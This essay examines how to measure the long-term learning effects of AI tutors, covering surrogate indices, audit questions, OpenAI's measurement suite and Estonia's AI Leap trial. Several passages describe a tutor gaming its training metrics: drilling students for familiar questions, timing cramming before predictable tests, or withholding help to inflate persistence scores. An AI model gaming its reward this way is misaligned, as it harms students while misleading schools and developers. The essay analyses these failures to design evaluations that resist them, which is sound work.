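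Even with a delayed test, the reward will favor a cramming session the night before if students keep using the tutor until the test and it can predict the date. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in online services. It reports on a workshop where 26 experts discussed how to judge long-term effects from short experiments. One participant described how a team could raise users' activity at seven days by sending a notification every seven days, which would break the usual link between activity at seven days and at 60. Testers can prevent cramming by ending access to the tutor early and choosing the test date at random.

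The problems on the transfer test also have to remain unfamiliar to students. If the test always puts equations into stories about taxis and phone bills, a tutor can drill students on those stories, and the test will measure near transfer at best.

### Results for a tutor that no longer exists

Khan Academy has been running about eight experiments a month on Khanmigo. If it had waited three months for each result, it would have started about two dozen more experiments by then and might have switched to a new language model, so a favorable result would apply to a version of the tutor that students no longer used.

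If the tutor changes during a trial, the trial measures the effect of a whole sequence of versions, and it is hard to tell which change helped. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the open problems. A developer can instead freeze one version for some students, but those students then miss several months of improvements.

Delayed tests are therefore most useful for decisions that will outlast a particular model. Whether to make students recall earlier material, or to withhold solutions until they have tried a problem, will probably still matter for next year's tutor, but the wording of a hint may not. A developer could use delayed tests for a few big choices about teaching and quicker tests for everything else. To run the delayed tests, it would have to assign students, rather than single conversations, to versions of the tutor for weeks at a time.

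### Predicting the later outcome from early measures

Economists have developed a way to estimate a long-term outcome without waiting for it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a single prediction of that outcome. The method needs a trial that records the early measures and a separate set of older records that includes both the early measures and the long-term outcome.

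The surrogate index is the average later outcome among past students who had the same early results and background:

surrogate index = expected later outcome, given early results and background

The researcher calculates this for every student in the trial. The difference in the average index between students with and without the tutor is the predicted long-term effect. In the simplest version, each early measure has a fixed weight:

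predicted later effect = (weight 1 × effect on measure 1) + (weight 2 × effect on measure 2)

For example, past records might show that students who score 1 SD higher on an end-of-unit test score 0.4 SD higher in next year's course, and that those who also score 1 SD higher on a test of unfamiliar problems score another 0.3 SD higher. A tutor that raises the two test scores by 0.20 and 0.10 SD then has a predicted effect on next year's score of (0.4 × 0.20) + (0.3 × 0.10), or 0.11 SD.

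The prediction is correct only under three assumptions. The trial must compare similar students, which random assignment ensures. Early results must also predict later success in the same way for the new students as for the old ones. The most demanding assumption, called surrogacy, is that the tutor affects the later outcome only through the early measures. If two students have the same background and the same early results, knowing which tutor each one had should then not help us predict how they will do next year.

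Surrogacy fails if a tutor changes something that the early measures miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of small classes, which may raise earnings through skills that test scores don't fully capture. Surrogacy can also fail if something unrecorded affects both early and later results. For instance, parents who pay for extra lessons may raise their child's scores this year and next. The weight on this year's score would then be too large, because it would include some of the parents' influence. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to solve this problem of unrecorded influences.

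The method has worked well in some tests. Athey and colleagues applied it to nine years of data on participants in a California job training program. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first year and a half of employment, earnings and welfare records. The predictions were close to the real long-term effects, with standard errors 35% smaller.

The method did less well in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023), which tested it on nine long-running trials in development economics. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average, partly because the early measures probably missed some of what the programs did. Its standard errors were about half those of the real long-term estimates, a gain in precision that would otherwise require nearly four times as many students. That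 would help a developer who can't recruit 6,270 students per group, but the bias is as large as the effect the developer is looking for. The method may still identify the better of two tutors if it underestimates both by the same amount.

Choosing between versions is closer to what online services do. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data at Netflix with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be successful. Overall agreement was high largely because most changes were not clear successes by either measure.

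The experts at the workshop also found that short-term and long-term effects are rarely opposite. The exceptions often involve quality. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, people spent less time on the service at first and more after a year. Use of a tutor that stops giving answers might follow a similar pattern. This suggests that a company should be most suspicious of short-term results when a change makes the tutor better but less immediately satisfying, although it doesn't show that learning behaves like engagement.

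According to Sigerson and colleagues, a complicated index often does little better than an early measurement of the outcome itself. For a tutor, this could mean using the transfer test after one week in place of the same test after three months. Teachers would find this easier to understand than a weighted prediction, and it would at least exclude gains that vanish within days.

### When the prediction becomes the target

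A surrogate index describes how early results and later success were related when nobody was training a tutor to raise the index. Optimization can change that relationship. Here are two versions of the tutor from the earlier example, with the same weights:

| Version | End-of-unit test | Unfamiliar problems | Predicted effect next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the index | +0.20 SD | +0.10 SD | +0.11 SD |
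| After training, with heavy drill | +0.50 SD | 0 | +0.20 SD |

The prediction has nearly doubled, but the true effect next year may have fallen almost to zero. The test received a large weight because past students who scored well on it mostly understood the material. The drilled students score as well but understand less. Among students with the same scores, knowing which tutor a student had now helps a lot in predicting how they will do next year, so surrogacy no longer holds.

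Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when an advertisement is informative, but not when it is clickbait. They recommend using several measures, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website, and say that using several tests would similarly reduce teaching to the test. This should help when a developer only compares a few finished tutors, but reinforcement learning can still find and exploit the measure that is easiest to raise relative to its weight.

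In the worst case, the early measure rises while the later outcome falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this the surrogate paradox and gives the example of a change to a service that increases engagement now but leads fewer people to stay.

Optimizing on a surrogate index can still be better than optimizing on the raw early measure. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), where the goal was 18-month revenue, a policy chosen with a surrogate index did well, while one chosen on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. But that kind of policy decides who receives an offer, so it has far fewer ways to manipulate the index than a tutor that writes every message.

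A developer who uses an index should keep following some students of the current tutor into the next year and recalculate the weights from their results. It would be safer still to leave the index out of training and use it only to choose between versions. The bigger obstacle is a lack of data. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several trials, but hardly any trials of AI tutors have delayed results. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that an index built from one kind of experiment may mislead in another, so an index built from years of human tutoring might fail for a chatbot.

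### Tests that are harder to coach for

Test makers can make the test harder to predict instead of moving it to a later date. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes a way to reward teachers that does not need comparable scores from year to year, so the test can be completely new each time.

Their scheme ranks each student within a comparison set of students who started at a similar level. Take a girl who scored near the 40th percentile last year. At the end of this year, she is ahead of 30 of the 50 students in her set, so her result is 60%. A teacher's rating is the average of such results across the class:

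rating = average share of comparable students whom each student outscored

A rating of 50% is typical. Only the order of the scores counts, so it doesn't matter whether this year's test was harder than last year's. Teachers have no reason to rehearse last year's questions or format. They also gain as much from helping a weak student overtake similar students as from helping a strong student do the same, so they have no incentive to concentrate on students near a pass mark.

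*Pay by Design*, a randomized trial in 216 primary schools in western China, supports the last point. It compared three ways of rewarding math teachers, along with a control group. Students learned more when their teachers were paid by percentile than when pay depended on the class's average score or average gain. The gains were spread broadly within each class, so the scheme looks like a good way to prevent triage. Researchers would need an audit test to find out whether it also prevents score inflation.

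The scheme also can't detect a change that all teachers make together. If they all stop teaching geometry because the test rarely includes it, nobody's rank changes. Barlevy and Neal would therefore track overall progress with a separate test that has no stakes.

Companies don't need a contest to get more out of an AI tutor, but contest-style rankings would let them change the test. An evaluator could rank students of several tutors against similar students and write a new test for every round. The format would have to change as well as the questions, because new questions of a familiar kind did not reveal the score inflation in the district that changed tests in 1987. Writing new tests is expensive, and some questions may turn out to be confusing or far too hard when a test is first used.

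Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin suggested a cheaper approach in 2010. Testers would build audit questions into the regular test, covering the same knowledge in ways that coaching for the usual questions would not prepare students for. If the ordinary questions always show a graph and ask for its slope, an audit question might describe a hill and ask how steep it is. Here is what the results might look like before and after a tutor has trained on the ordinary questions:

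| | Ordinary questions | Audit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students of the untrained tutor | 60% correct | 50% correct |
| Students of the trained tutor | 75% correct | 53% correct |
| Difference | 15 points | 3 points |

The 12-point gap would strongly suggest that training had mostly taught the tutor to prepare students for the usual questions. A low score on the audit questions alone would not be strong evidence of this, because those questions may be harder.

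The test does not have to be much longer. If 1,000 students each answer four audit questions from a pool of 80, the tester has 4,000 answers, enough for a fairly precise average but not for a useful audit score for each student. Audit questions become less useful once the tutor's developers have seen them. After seeing the hill question, for example, they can add hills to the tutor's lessons. Audit scores must also stay out of the tutor's reward, or training will raise them in the same way as the ordinary scores.

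### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* introduced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which is meant to measure more than test scores. OpenAI is developing it with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University. OpenAI argues that a short trial with a test at the end doesn't show how students' habits change as they use AI, and could fail to detect that students lost motivation or persistence while their short-term recall improved.

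The suite grew out of a trial of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with Google's AI summaries switched off. The other students could use one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. OpenAI compared the control group with everyone who had access to study mode, whether or not they used it much.

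Students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and some students had lost study time to technical problems. The 15% is relative to the control group's score, so it is not an effect size. If the control group averaged 60 out of 100, the gain would be nine points, which is 0.45 SD if the scores had an SD of 20 and 0.30 SD if it was 30. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether study mode's teaching instructions made the difference.

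OpenAI drew a reasonable conclusion, that it needed to know whether such gains last. Its suite, however, is much broader than a delayed exam:

| Part of the suite | What it does | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches | This changes the tutor and measures nothing |
| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in conversations and label features such as engagement | Longer conversations may contain more of them |
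| Quality graders | Score whether the student reached a goal and how well the model taught | Automated judges can reward the appearance of good teaching |
| Longitudinal graders | Track a student's persistence, engagement and study strategies over time | Confusing explanations can also make students persist for longer |
| Standardized measures | Test memory, creativity and critical thinking with existing third-party instruments | A few months of tutoring may hardly affect such general abilities |

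Partners can add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations where they have them. Without those, most of the suite measures what students do while using ChatGPT. A student who plans carefully because the tutor asks for a plan every time will look better on the suite, but may not plan at all when working alone. A school would have to watch the student work without the tutor to detect this.

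OpenAI also means the suite to be a target, describing it as a way to improve models based on the outcomes it measures. That is sensible if the measures are good, but using them as targets makes them more likely to be distorted, as Campbell's law describes. For example, a tutor could raise a persistence score by withholding help that a stuck student needs.

Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* argues that it is suspicious when a company has to "invent a new measure to show that your product works". The suspicion is fair, because a company with a dozen measures can emphasize whichever ones improve. But OpenAI reported the disappointing neuroscience result, and critics of test scores had asked for broader measures long before any company was selling AI tutors. Outside partners and third-party tests also provide some protection, although Tartu and Stanford are helping to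 develop the suite as well as validate it.

OpenAI and its partners could answer much of the objection by publishing in advance which measures will decide whether the tutor has succeeded, and by having someone with no part in designing the suite collect the final results. OpenAI has given governments similar advice. Its November 2026 report on AI in education recommends independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto, according to the Korean summary *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026). The report also warns that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning.

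### The trial in Estonia

The suite's largest test is a randomized trial in Estonia, where OpenAI planned to study nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The trial is part of AI Leap, a national program that gives upper secondary schools a version of ChatGPT that guides students toward an answer. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the developers continually check this app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it asks students to explain their reasoning, and adjust it where it falls short. The developers are thus already optimizing the app on teaching practice while researchers test whether it improves learning.

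The researchers will combine students' conversations with standardized tests and measures of motivation, persistence and study strategies. Even with 20,000 students, they may struggle to detect an effect. By March 2026, about two months after the app's national release, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used it each week. If the app raised scores by 0.10 SD among the 7,700 and did nothing for anyone else, the average effect across all 20,000 would be about 0.04 SD. By the formula for delayed tests, the researchers would need about 10,600 students per group to detect that effect, and two groups of that size would need slightly more students than the whole program has. Good data on earlier scores would reduce the number needed, and higher use since March would make the average effect larger.

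All students in the program could use the app from late January, so the researchers also can't simply compare students with and without access after that date. They could compare versions of the app, or different ways of introducing it. Those comparisons would help OpenAI and teachers, but Estonia still wouldn't know what students would have learned without the app.

*OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* reports that no learning results had appeared by November. On average, 182 respondents rated their satisfaction with the app 3.07 out of 5, which is little evidence about learning either way. OpenAI (2026) had already announced in May that it was using the suite in deployments with other governments, and Eurydice, a European network that reports on education systems, wrote in November that AI Leap was expanding to vocational schools. Governments often have to decide before a trial finishes, which is a practical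 limit on any target that takes a long time to measure.

The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics recommends an even broader standard in its risk analysis. As AI Leap summarizes it, the app should be judged by whether it supports students' all-round development, deep learning, teachers' professionalism and the goals of Estonian education. This standard reflects Biesta's question about the purpose of schooling. But a developer can't train on "all-round development" without first choosing how to measure it, and any measure would be another proxy.

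### Adding measures together or setting limits

A developer who uses several measures still needs a rule for choosing the best tutor. One rule is to add the measures into a single weighted score. The alternative is to choose the tutor with the largest learning gain among those that stay within fixed limits on every other measure.

Here are three imaginary tutors. The composite gives 60% of the weight to the immediate gain and 40% to the delayed gain, while the other rule picks the largest immediate gain among tutors with a delayed gain of at least 0.05 SD:

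| Tutor | Immediate gain | Delayed gain | Composite | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.160 | Yes |
| B | 0.40 SD | 0 | 0.240 | No |
| C | 0.22 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.156 | Yes |

B ranks first on the composite, although its students retain nothing, because its large immediate gain makes up for the lack of a delayed gain. Giving the delayed gain more weight would change this result, but a similar tutor with an even larger immediate gain could still rank first. The minimum for delayed gain excludes B regardless of its immediate gain. C then ranks above A, although A's students retain more, because retention above the minimum earns no extra credit.

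A limit therefore suits requirements that nobody should be able to trade away, such as being factually accurate, not handing over answers, and not leaving the weakest students worse off than they would be with a textbook. EDUARDO's gates work this way in training. A composite suits outcomes where more is always better and people can agree on how to weigh them against each other. But they may not agree. For example, a parent might accept slightly lower algebra scores for a child who has stopped dreading math, while a school with an exam in June might not. OpenAI expects "no silver bullet in terms of what to optimize for" and wants education systems to decide on such trade-offs themselves.

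Because measured gains are noisy, some tutors will land on the wrong side of any limit. With 1,570 students per group, a measured effect has a standard error of about 0.036 SD. If the lower limit is 0.05 SD, a tutor with a true delayed gain of 0.10 SD would fail about 8% of the time, and a tutor with no delayed gain would pass equally often. A company that enters ten versions with no delayed gain has a more than 50% chance of getting at least one through. Any rule with limits therefore needs a cap on the number of attempts.

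Changes in a composite score are also hard to explain. The workshop experts preferred simple measures because managers want to know why a score moved, and lose trust when nobody can tell them. A school would have the same difficulty understanding why a tutor's rating rose from 71 to 74 on a composite of 12 measures.

### One way to divide the tests

Developers and schools don't have to use the same target for every decision. A tutor in training needs a result within minutes, while a school that is signing a contract for three years can wait for better evidence. One possible arrangement would use four tests:

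| Purpose | Test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Simulated students' gains on new problems, with firm limits on errors and handover | Developer |
| Choosing a version | Real students' unassisted scores a week later, on mixed problems | Developer |
| Purchase | Real students' scores on unfamiliar problems three months later, with a new format each year | Independent body |
| Checking the purchase test | A held-back test of the same subject, which decides no contract | Independent body |

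A shortcut that works in training would then have to pass three tests. A tutor that exploits a quirk of the simulated student would probably produce no gain when real students take a test a week later. One that has students cram facts might do better in the one-week comparison but worse after three months. The developer would also reserve the one-week test for a few promising versions, because repeated use would turn it into another training target.

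Schools would choose which tutors to buy based on the three-month results, so companies would eventually learn to aim for them. The held-back test is meant to show when this has happened. The independent body would give it to a random fifth of the students in the purchase trials and keep the questions from companies, schools and the tutors. With ten tutors and 3,140 students in each group of each tutor's trial, about 6,280 tutored students and the same number of comparison students would take the test, enough to detect an average effect of 0.05 SD.

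If average gains on the purchase test rose from 0.05 to 0.15 SD over three years while gains on the held-back test stayed at 0.05, the body would have good reason to replace the purchase test. It would publish this comparison only for all tutors combined, because a published held-back score for each tutor would soon become a target too. As a result, a school might not learn that its own tutor had one of the largest gaps between gains on the two tests.

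The arrangement would also be expensive. The purchase trials for ten tutors, each with its own comparison group, would need more than 60,000 students a year. That is three times as many as in AI Leap, whose pilot year has a budget of €4 million. Sharing one comparison group would cut the number by almost half, but small companies still couldn't afford the trials. A body funded by large companies' fees would have a reason to please them, so governments would probably have to cover most of the cost.

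The hardest part would be deciding which updates to allow after a tutor passes. If the company can replace the model the next day, the school is buying a version nobody has tested, but banning updates could leave students with an outdated tutor for a year when much better ones are available. The independent body could allow updates that do no worse than the approved version on a one-week test with real students, and repeat the three-month trial whenever the company changes how the tutor teaches. Some harmful updates would get through, because a one-week test can't detect a gain that fades in the second month.
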